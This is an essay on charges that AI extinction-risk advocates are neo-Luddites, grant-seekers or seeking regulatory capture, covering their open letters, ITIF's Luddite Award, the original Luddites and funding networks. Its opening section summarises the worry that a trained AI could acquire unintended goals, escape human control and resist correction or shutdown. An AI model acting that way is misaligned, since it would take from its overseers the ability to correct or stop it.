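# Whether AI existential-risk advocacy is neo-Luddism or a bid for research money: the charges and the replies

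## Who warns of extinction from AI, and what they are accused of

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since about 2014, a number of scientists, donors and technology executives have argued publicly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk. They have also funded research on it and lobbied governments to regulate AI or stop the most ambitious work. Existential-risk advocacy refers to all of these activities. Many opponents think the argument is wrong. Others criticize the advocates themselves, accusing them of hating technology, seeking money for themselves or trying to lock out competitors.

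### The worry itself

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the broad abilities of a human being. Superintelligence would go further. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The fear, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) summarizes it, is that such a system could escape human control and cause catastrophic harm. This could happen without anyone designing the system to be malicious. Developers train a system rather than writing out its goals line by line, so it may end up with goals they did not intend. If it is also better than people at planning and persuasion, they may be unable to correct it or switch it off. An essayist in the magazine Palladium,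 who is hostile to the advocates, summarizes the argument fairly: more intelligent beings outcompete less intelligent ones, as humans outcompeted the mastodons, and an AI will not share human values unless engineers succeed at the very hard task of making it share them. The argument depends on many premises, including that current methods can produce a superintelligence and that it would be more or less all-powerful compared with us. The essayist rates the premises from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven".

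Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals match what people want. AI safety research is broader and includes any research meant to keep AI systems reliable, controllable and harmless, whatever the size of the potential harm. Someone can spend a career on it without believing that AI could kill everyone. Much of it concerns harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and job loss.

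### The people who give the warning

They are not one party, and an accusation that is plausible against one group can be absurd against another.

The best-known academics are Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing the technology; and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the dangers, according to the British magazine Prospect. All three made their names by advancing AI, so it is odd to accuse them of hostility to technology. The charge that they want research money is less odd, because Russell and Bengio have both signed appeals for more spending on safety research, and universities do a good deal of that research.

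Nonprofits funded by donations also warn of extinction. The most pessimistic of them is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, specialises in open letters. The Center for AI Safety, led by Dan Hendrycks, organised the one-sentence statement on extinction that many company heads signed in 2023.

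Much of the money for work on AI existential risk comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It began with global poverty, but many of its thinkers later turned to dangers that could cut off future generations, especially AI, according to Texas Public Radio's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*. As a rule of thumb, the guide describes effective altruists as funding the research and "safetyists" as doing it and campaigning, but the groups overlap, and the guide itself counts Yudkowsky among the effective altruists. One of the movement's main funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at the AI company Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's co-founders. Critics can point to these ties and to Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter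 of the movement whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023 after his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. In September 2026 the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Some of the early money came from individuals outside the movement's institutions, such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have also given the warning. They head frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, so they are building the thing they warn about. According to Axios, such fears were one reason OpenAI was founded in 2015; its founders trusted a nonprofit with AGI more than they trusted Google. The companies now have a great deal of money at stake, and Anthropic has since gone public, as TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* mentions.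 *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their employers' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

The last group campaigns for a pause or a ban. It includes the organisation Pause AI and politicians from both ends of American politics. Senator Bernie Sanders wants an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, wants to slow development and cut China off from American AI. The company heads disagree with the campaigners. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", and he fears that authoritarian states would reach powerful AI first. Earlier that year, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) had complained of "doomerism"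 and of people who called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

"Doomer" is a word opponents use for people who warn of extinction from AI. According to an essay in Palladium, many of these people find it somewhat offensive, while others have adopted it for lack of a better term, because people with smaller worries had taken up first "AI safety" and then "AI alignment". The essayist adds that some so-called doomers denounce other opponents of AI as Luddites.

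### Chronology

- May 2014. The physicist Stephen Hawking published a newspaper article with Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which they urged readers to ask what they could do "to improve the chances of reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks". They also complained that hardly anyone outside four small nonprofits did serious research on the matter, a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, one of the four, quoted on its website. Tegmark had co-founded another of them, and Hawking advised a third. In the same year Nick Bostrom, the Oxford institute's director, published *Superintelligence*, the book that gave the argument its fullest form.
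- 24 October 2014. Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) records. He was already an investor in AI companies, Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* noted.
- 11 January 2015. More than 70 researchers and others put their names to an open letter on AI research, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. It came out of a private conference which, as Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, disclosed, the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn had paid for. The text is mild. It contains a request for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", a hope of curing disease and poverty, and nothing about extinction. The list of signatories in the Future of Life Institute's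 *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later a prominent sceptic about extinction, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who now argues against any slowdown.
- 29 March 2023. The press reported the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they would not, governments should impose a moratorium. The signatories denied that they wanted "a pause on AI development in general", and among much else they asked for public funding of safety research. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names at release, the heads of two AI companies among them. By early May there were 27,565.
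- 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed, a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, and so did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* put the total at more than 350 people working in AI. On the same day the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether it was all a marketing ploy.
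- 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute released a demand to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) gives an idea of the coalition, which also included Bannon. Russell insisted that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures, a description that sits awkwardly with the word "prohibition". The institute's website later showed 134,015 signatures.
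- 8 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.
- 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slower pace of improvement in AI models, and Altman agreed within hours. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.
- 30 November 2026. Amodei asked for legislation, including a power for the government to block the training or release of a model. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how intelligent a superintelligence may become, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact on human control. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen observed, there were still no new laws.

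The demands have grown considerably over these twelve years. The signatories of 2015 wanted research, and LeCun and Huang could sign on to that. A prohibition is a much larger demand, so critics who call "the doomers" extreme should specify which of these documents they mean.

### The charges

Three accusations come up again and again:

- Neo-Luddism: the advocates oppose modern technologies as such, or their spread, and extinction is only the latest reason they give.
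- Fundraising: they frighten donors and governments into paying for their own research.
- Regulatory capture: frontier developers and their allies talk of catastrophe in order to get rules that they can afford and smaller competitors cannot.

A few people call themselves neo-Luddites, but in this debate the label is nearly always an insult. A Washington think tank, for example, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to the people raising the alarm about AI. Regulatory capture generally means that rules come to serve the firms they ought to restrain, or that officials create them for that purpose. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, used the term for Amodei's proposals of November 2026. Amodei had already written in September that Anthropic's warnings got it accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

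These accusations do not form a single case. A critic who accuses the same person of both neo-Luddism and regulatory capture contradicts himself, because a Luddite wants no AI and a would-be monopolist wants it for himself. Both charges are hard to apply to Musk, who signed the letter for a pause in March 2023 and launched his own AI company that year. Perhaps he hoped to hold his rivals back while he caught up, or perhaps he was sincerely afraid and decided to build a safer system himself, but neither motive implies that he dislikes technology. A critic can consistently call the Pause AI activist a Luddite and Altman a monopolist, and both could be true of one coalition, but evidence against Altman is then no evidence against the activist. The fundraising charge is compatible with either of the others, since a person may want grants whether or not he wants AI to exist, but it fits Tallinn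 badly because he was a donor.

### Intention, effect and truth

A good deal of the quarrel comes from running together claims that need different evidence.

Some charges are about what an advocate intends, such as the claim that Altman signed the extinction statement to advertise his product. One could check this against his private correspondence, if it ever became public, or against what he did when caution cost his company money. The statement itself is not much help, because an honest signatory and a cynical one would both have signed it.

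Claims about effect concern what the advocacy does, regardless of intent. An essayist in Palladium argues that the advocates inspired the founding of OpenAI and other laboratories by spreading the belief that superintelligence is achievable and supremely powerful. If so, people who sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster helped to start the race they feared. Axios's account of OpenAI's origins partly fits this claim, since fear of AGI was among the founders' motives, but nobody can say whether they would have built a laboratory anyway. The complaint that talk of extinction distracts governments from present harms is also about effect, so the advocates' sincerity would not refute it.

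Some claims are about the danger itself. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and Hinton called this "not unreasonable", according to Prospect. Whether they are right depends on how AI systems turn out and how well people learn to control them, not on Hubinger's salary.

Real arguments often fall into more than one of these categories. Sacks's phrase "regulatory capture" sounds like an accusation of bad faith, but the reason he gives, as VandeHei and Allen quote him, is about the effect of Amodei's rules. He says they would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that makers of small custom models cannot. He could be right about this even if Amodei is sincere and the danger is real.

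## The charge of neo-Luddism and the replies to it

The word "neo-Luddism" goes back to the English textile workers who broke machines two centuries ago. Critics who apply it to Geoffrey Hinton or Elon Musk may mean that these men hate technology, which is easy to refute, or that their warnings do as much damage as if they hated it, which is harder to refute. The think tank that made the charge famous first argued something close to the first claim and later argued the second.

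### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington think tank that promotes policies to speed up innovation. Its annual Luddite Award is a mock honour for whoever has done most to obstruct it. On 21 December 2015 ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees and invited the public to vote online. One entry was for "alarmists" about an "artificial intelligence apocalypse", with Musk and Hawking as examples. Another was for people who wanted a ban on "killer robots", with Hawking again and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Most of the others had nothing to do with AI, such as the paper industry, which opposed electronic labels, and a campaign against genetically modified food. Price (2015) pointed out in *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* that Musk's company SpaceX launched a rocket and brought it back to Earth that same week.

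In January 2016 ITIF declared the alarmists the winners, with 27 per cent of the vote in a field of ten. That was a clear lead, but an open poll run by a think tank is poor evidence of what the public believes.

ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, argued roughly that AI will raise productivity and wages and create jobs, but that this requires public and private investment and people willing to adopt it. Talk of doomsday, in his view, scares the public and policymakers, which reduces both investment and adoption and so delays or prevents the benefits. ITIF's report, in a passage that Gizmodo quoted, put the danger itself "more like a century than a decade" away. According to The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015), Atkinson thought the campaign could end all funding except "money for how to control, rather than enable AI". He reasoned that no legislator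 would want to be remembered as the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race.

Atkinson accused Musk and Hawking of giving "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse that he saw spreading through society, not of being Luddites themselves. "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not", he said when he announced the result. He also said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research.

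This was a considerable retreat. A month earlier, in its summary of the nominations, ITIF (2015) had described neo-Luddites as people who want to "foil technological progress" and seek a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change". Atkinson no longer claimed that the two most famous nominees wanted these things. His remaining claim, about effects, could still be true, but one would check it against research budgets rather than anyone's character.

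ITIF had always used the word loosely. The previous year's award went to Arizona, Michigan, New Jersey and Texas for stopping Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, though those states presumably had no objection to cars themselves. A year later, ITIF applied the label to Musk. In ITIF's usage, a Luddite is anyone whose rules or ideas slow down a new product, for whatever reason. Calling someone a Luddite in this sense doesn't show that slowing the product was a mistake, so ITIF still has to argue for that separately.

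### A confusion between two letters

The Future of Life Institute organized two open letters in 2015. The first, in January, was a mild letter on AI research. In the second, in July, the signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. ITIF objected to the letters in separate nominations, and the nomination for the January letter won.

Several journalists confused the two nominations. Blum, in *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, wrote that Musk and Hawking were nominated for signing the July letter against killer robots. After the vote, Patel, in *Tech Think Tank Gives Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Annual 'Luddite Award'*, also wrongly took the winning entry to refer to that letter. Bolton (2016), in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, treated the two nominations as one and added that ITIF had not named the two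 men directly, although its December announcement had. Gizmodo correctly distinguished the two nominations.

The mistake made ITIF's position look sillier than it was. Many people who love technology oppose particular weapons, so a reader of Blum would conclude that the charge was absurd and never learn of the argument about investment. ITIF was partly to blame, since it named Hawking in both entries and Atkinson compared the campaign against autonomous weapons to "the fight over artificial intelligence".

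Even without the confusion, ITIF chose its target badly. The word "alarmist" fits Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", which Atkinson also brought up, much better than it fits a letter asking for more research.

### From "Luddite" to "doomer"

The best-known later version of the charge comes from Marc Andreessen, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist. His *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published that October, lists enemies that are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", as quoted by 404 Media. ITIF had similarly written in 2015 that neo-Luddites wield bad ideas instead of sledgehammers. Andreessen described a six-decade campaign "against technology and against life". He said it had gone under names including existential risk, sustainability, the precautionary principle, tech ethics and risk management.

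He also wrote that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom a suppressed AI could have saved is "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) highlighted the passage. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argues that the medical argument would have been powerful on its own, but that he spoiled it with the list.

The medical argument deserves an answer, which depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over eight billion. If advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. If AI would prevent only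 a tenth of deaths, a tenth of that reduction would be enough. So Andreessen has to believe that a year's delay would barely reduce the risk, and he may be right. The essayist in Palladium complains that the advocates can hardly ever name a mechanism by which slower development would lead to wiser decisions. The obvious candidate is that safety researchers would have longer to work before the dangerous systems arrive, but this helps only if they make progress in the extra time and developers then use the results.

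By 2025 and 2026 the critics were using other words. The Palladium essay describes the advocates as trying to "cripple" AI through "weaponized regulation". In January 2026 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed a "doomer" mindset, and Fortune (2026) reported his view that calls for more safety infrastructure amount to abandoning the race for dominance in AI. Atkinson had made the same kind of argument about effects, but his concern was lost investment rather than a lost race. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September and went on television to warn about AI, The Daily Wire dismissed him as a "random guy" in an article about AI "hysteria". "Hysteria" and "doomer" are in one respect more accurate than "Luddite", because they accuse a person of too much fear, and someone who has spent his career building AI could at least be too afraid of it.

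### The replies

Two days after the nominations, Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University published "If Elon Musk is a Luddite, count me in!" in The Conversation. He pointed to missed early warnings about past scientific breakthroughs and asked whether caution was really neo-Luddite. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks warnings are always hysterical. But it doesn't establish how many warnings about past inventions turned out to be false, which we would need to know to decide how much attention the next one deserves.

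Two of the people under attack replied the next day. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) observed that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, the founders of computer science and control theory, had both thought superhuman machines might cause trouble for humanity. They argued that if these two and Bill Gates are Luddites, the word no longer means anything. They added that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed at least one of the year's two open letters. The goal, they said, was "not to slow down AI research" but to ensure it could continue, because a few conspicuous failures of control would damage public confidence far more than a discussion of risks. On the weapons ban, they noted that biologists and chemists had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and that both fields flourished afterward.

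The list of famous names refutes the claim about intention but does little against the claim about effects. Great inventors can start a panic as easily as anyone else, and perhaps more easily because people listen to them.

In April 2016 the journal *Nature* joined the debate with an editorial. Symons's *Artificial concerns?*, on the website BioEdge, reported that the editors accepted they could not rule out machines improving themselves beyond human control, but thought it misleading to reduce every worry about AI to that one. They went on to discuss surveillance and mass unemployment. The editorial is a good defence of people who study surveillance, but it helps Hawking less, because his fear was the one the editors treated as extreme.

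*Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, an ACM Ubiquity post from February 2016, disputes the premise that innovation is good in itself. The writer notes that criminal networks innovate too, and asks whether supporters of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty or the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, were Luddites. He shares some of ITIF's impatience, because he thinks fears of vaccination and genetically modified food are unfounded, but he wants critics to point out the errors instead of calling people names. He does not entirely follow this advice himself, since he suggests that ITIF may have been pleasing the technology companies that provide most of its funding, and remarks that Atkinson has, to his knowledge, contributed nothing substantive to science.

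Stuart Russell returned to the subject in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from the book, responds to Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who had compared the fear of killer robots to weavers throwing their shoes into the looms. Etzioni attributed the fear to ignorance, saying that people do not know what a new technology will do to them and imagine the rest. Russell answers that one can hardly call Turing, Wiener or Marvin Minsky ignorant about computers. He adds that calling AI researchers Luddites is like accusing nuclear engineers of Luddism when they point out that a fission reaction needs controlling.

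Russell also answers Mark Zuckerberg's claim that anyone arguing against AI is arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses. Russell says this is backwards, because there will be no benefits if people do not deal with the risks. He points to nuclear power, which several countries gave up or planned to give up after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Between 1991 and 2010 the industry added new capacity at about a tenth of the annual rate it had reached just before Chernobyl.

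Atkinson could use the same history for the opposite purpose, arguing that public fear, rather than the number of casualties, stopped the reactors, and that people have breathed more coal smoke as a result. Both readings are plausible, but Russell's is stronger where an accident would be very large. However, Russell's comparison with engineers has a narrower scope than its admirers suppose. It answers the charge of neo-Luddism for people who want control rods in the reactor, but whether it does so for people who want no reactors depends on their reasons.

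### What the Luddites broke

Nearly everyone on both sides of this quarrel takes "Luddite" to mean a person who fears machines, which historians have long known to be wrong.

The Luddite movement began in Nottinghamshire in 1811, spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812, and continued on and off until 1816. Maynard (2023) explains in *Afraid you’ll lose your job to ChatGPT?* that the textile trade of the time relied on manual knitting frames and a skilled workforce. The Nottinghamshire knitters therefore worked with machines every day, and the stocking frame was already about two hundred years old. They smashed the frames of employers who cut wages or made cheap, shoddy stockings, and often spared those of employers who paid the agreed rate. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth by hand with heavy shears, attacked machines that did replace them. In Lancashire the targets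 included power looms.

E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) lists the Luddites' demands, including a legal minimum wage, a duty on employers to find work for men displaced by machines, and the right to form trade unions. Unions were illegal, and Eric Hobsbawm, in his 1952 essay "The Machine Breakers", called the machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Parliament responded in 1812 by making frame-breaking punishable by death. Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) retells the story as a fight over who profits from automation.

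Atkinson wrote that Ned Ludd, the movement's legendary leader, wanted to "halt industrial progress". He was wrong about the knitters and at most half right about the croppers, who wanted to get rid of particular machines. Etzioni was also wrong, because the croppers correctly foresaw what the shearing frame would do to their livelihood.

The people who later took the name went further. Chellis Glendinning, an American psychologist, published "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" in 1990. She too denied being against technology as such, and wanted people to judge each technology by its effects on communities and the distribution of power. But she also wanted to dismantle nuclear technologies, synthetic chemicals, genetic engineering, television and computers. Kirkpatrick Sale, who wrote *Rebels Against the Future* (1995), blamed industrial civilisation as a whole, and that year he smashed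 a computer with a sledgehammer on a New York stage.

### The advocates' record

The leading advocates are close to the opposite of neo-Luddites such as Glendinning and Sale. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the forerunner of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence sooner, and only later decided that it would probably kill everyone. His present plan, according to the Palladium essay, is to hold AI back until researchers find a way to make people more intelligent. That might well mean genetic engineering, which is on Glendinning's list. The advocates also believe, according to the same essay, that a superintelligence with the right goals could build a world better than our most optimistic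 hopes.

The company heads are even more enthusiastic. Altman published "The Intelligence Age" in 2024, and Amodei followed within weeks with "Machines of Loving Grace". Both essays are about the good that AI could do. Platformer found them notable because the two men had spent years warning that AI could be destructive. When an interviewer asked Altman in 2026 whether he would discuss decelerating AI with the White House, he answered "I wouldn't use the word deceleration" and spoke of a need to "pace it", according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*.

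Bostrom turned this combination of hope and fear into a principle he called differential technological development. He argued that inventors cannot simply stop inventing, but that a society has some influence over the order in which inventions arrive. It should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise the risk of extinction, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies. In biology this would mean developing better vaccines and better detection of new diseases before the tools for making pathogens become cheap. In AI it would mean developing methods for controlling a system before building the system. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defended a similar idea in a November 2023 essay, partly as an answer to Andreessen. He wanted to accelerate technology but to favour defence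 over attack.

The principle is hard to apply because somebody has to decide in advance which technologies are protective, and in AI the same work is often both protective and dangerous. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training language models on human ratings of their answers. This made the models better behaved, but it also helped turn them into products used by hundreds of millions of people, which brought in money to build larger models.

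Andreessen believes AI will deliver most other technologies, so he would also object that a person who welcomes every invention except AI is, in practice, against progress. The advocates' transhumanist credentials show that their reasons are not Sale's, which is enough to refute the charge as ITIF first made it. But they do not answer Andreessen's objection, because they have no bearing on how much good a delay would prevent.

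Supporters of Bostrom's principle seldom mention that half of it resembles a Luddite demand. In 1812 one group of Luddites demanded an act of Parliament against all machinery "hurtful to Commonality", meaning the common good. They too wanted to sort machines by their effects and suppress the harmful ones. The harms differ, however. The croppers objected to losing their living to machines that worked as the owners intended, while existential-risk advocates fear machines that act in ways nobody intended and leave their owners no better off than anyone else.

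### Calls for a ban

The defence in 2015 was that nobody wanted to slow AI research down. It still held in 2019 but has since weakened. Russell's book included a joke, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), about how little the two sides differed. The sceptics thought that a couple of bright people should start work on the problem, but that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. The believers thought that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, but that a couple of bright people should start work on the problem. By March 2023 both Russell and Tegmark had signed the call for a six-month pause, and by October 2025 they had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. According to the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Altman and Amodei did not sign the second call.

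Atkinson might say that he predicted this. The advocates could reply that AI has changed more than they have, and that they can consistently demand safeguards now that they saw no need for earlier. His assurance that the danger was about a century away looks much weaker now that the heads of the leading companies are themselves discussing limits on superintelligence.

A demand to ban one technology is not neo-Luddism in Glendinning's or Sale's sense. Scientists already accept limits of this kind, and Russell cites the ethical agreements that restrain gene editing. But the comparison with biological weapons, which he and Tegmark used in 2015, no longer works as well, because banning those weapons gave up very little that anyone wanted for peaceful purposes, while banning superintelligence might mean giving up cures for diseases.

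The terms of a ban therefore matter a great deal. The October 2025 statement would allow its prohibition to be lifted once there is scientific consensus and public support. Even if these conditions prove impossible to meet, making the prohibition permanent in practice, the conditions themselves are not objections to the technology.

Senator Bernie Sanders goes further and wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar put their names to a bill for a ban. A permanent ban is the hardest case for the advocates, partly because it sounds Luddite and partly because of how they define existential catastrophe, which includes lost prospects as well as extinction. If engineers could one day make superintelligence safe, and if it is the only way to the future Bostrom hopes for, then giving it up forever would itself be an existential catastrophe. A transhumanist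 should therefore want any ban to include a way to lift it. This objection does not apply to Sanders, who is not a transhumanist. He has campaigned for workers for decades, and the effect of automation on their jobs is a large part of his case against the AI companies. He therefore has more in common with the Nottinghamshire knitters than Bostrom or Musk do, though that is an insult only to those who think badly of the knitters.

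### Luddites who do not fear extinction

Some people now proudly call themselves Luddites, but they are mostly not the people who warn of extinction. "I'm a Luddite. You should be one too", a 2021 article in The Conversation by Jathan Sadowski of Monash University, is about gig work, the extraction of personal data and management by algorithm. The Hollywood unions that oppose generative AI have much the same concerns as the original Luddites of 1811, though they do not break machines. The Palladium essayist, who dislikes them all, rightly lists the unions as a separate faction from the people who fear extinction.

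Merchant is the clearest case, since he has both adopted the Luddite label and attacked existential-risk advocates. In a March 2023 Los Angeles Times column, he argued that AI companies want the public to fear their products, because a machine that might end the world sounds worth paying for.

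## The charge that warnings are a way to raise money

Merchant was writing about companies, which have products to sell. Nonprofits have donors instead, and other critics think that fear works on donors too. They describe a cycle:

1. Someone claims that AI could kill everyone. Donors who want to do as much good as possible find this hard to ignore, because almost any other cause looks small beside the survival of humanity.
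2. The donors pay for institutes to study the danger.
3. The institutes train researchers and policy staff, who move on to think tanks, newspapers and congressional offices and repeat the claim there.
4. Politicians and journalists hear the claim from many directions and take it for a consensus of experts, which makes the next donor easier to persuade.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of the technology industry, has spent years documenting who funds warnings about AI. According to Fortune (2025), she has catalogued hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or moratoriums, and she traces much of their money to a small circle of donors in effective altruism, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In November 2025 David Sacks cited her research when he argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured, and he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind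 it. Her research supports his claim about donors much better than his claim about public distrust, since people can worry about their jobs, or about a chatbot doing their children's homework, without being prompted by a donor-funded group.

Weiss-Blatt often objects to the last step, the appearance of consensus. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) criticized a documentary that set Yudkowsky beside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as if the two were equally expert. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* similarly calls on reporters to tell readers that two communities shape the discussion of AI risk: effective altruism and the "rationality" movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings.

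The most elaborate version comes from the Substack author Kevin Bass, whose September 2026 post drew nearly five million views. Bass (2026) adds company shares to the funding cycle. Moskovitz put Anthropic stock into his foundation, which supports groups that warn about AI and, Bass says, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models. When Anthropic grows, its stock rises and the foundation can pay for more warnings, whether or not the danger has grown. Pirate Wires has extended the argument to the newly rich staff of AI companies, who will probably give through a few organisations close to effective altruism, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy.

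### Lying for grants and hiring believers

In its crude form, the charge is that the advocates do not believe what they say and say it for the money. The chronology counts against this, because prominent advocates took up the subject when other causes were more lucrative. By 2014, when Hawking and his co-authors could name only four small nonprofits in the field, Yudkowsky had been giving his warning for about a decade. The blog Astral Codex Ten cites a 62-page debate on superintelligence from October 2013 in which Amodei took part, when he had no job in the technology industry. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI.

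The stronger form of the charge is that funding can make alarm look more common than it is, even if everyone is honest. Suppose that one computer scientist in ten thinks AI is likely to cause extinction. A donor who wants to prevent this sets up an institute, and only the worried scientists apply, because the others would rather work on something else. A reporter who calls five of the institute's experts will hear five sincere warnings, although nine in ten computer scientists still don't think extinction is likely. Over time, the imbalance is reinforced, since a researcher who comes to think the danger is small has less reason to stay and less chance of another grant.

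A little direct evidence of this comes from Washington. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a researcher on AI and biosecurity, speaking anonymously for fear of losing funding, complained that repetition had led policy staff to treat existential risk as a given, and that they had skipped the research into whether there is a risk at all. One unnamed person is weak evidence, but if the fear was justified, funding pressure was discouraging at least one sceptic from speaking openly.

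The early advocates' sincerity doesn't refute this version of the charge. If anything, it supports it, because founders who sincerely believe in a danger are likely to hire people who agree with them.

A better reply is based on opinion outside the funded institutes. Astral Codex Ten cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. But Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has taken money from Open Philanthropy, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its future. Still, most respondents did not owe their careers to Moskovitz, so selection by donors cannot explain much of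 their worry.

It also matters whether the belief or the money came first. Yoshua Bengio now belongs on any map of the network, because he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 with support from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. But he began warning of extinction in 2023, so that support cannot be why he changed his mind.

Selection of this kind happens in every field. People who think malaria is unimportant rarely join malaria institutes. But malaria researchers can count cases, so a donor with a bad theory of malaria can find out within a few years. There are no past human extinctions to count, so a mistaken belief about the risk could survive in well-funded institutes for a long time. This seems to me the most serious part of the charge, and it would be just as serious if every advocate had good motives.

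### The donors

Musk made the first large gift, agreeing to give $10 million within days of the mild open letter of January 2015. He had attended the conference in Puerto Rico that produced the letter. The Future of Life Institute used part of his money and about $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy to run a grant competition. In July it awarded about $7 million to 37 of roughly 300 applicants. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a research centre under Nick Bostrom, and Stuart Russell received more than $300,000. Both men had signed the January letter, which asked for the kind of research these grants funded.

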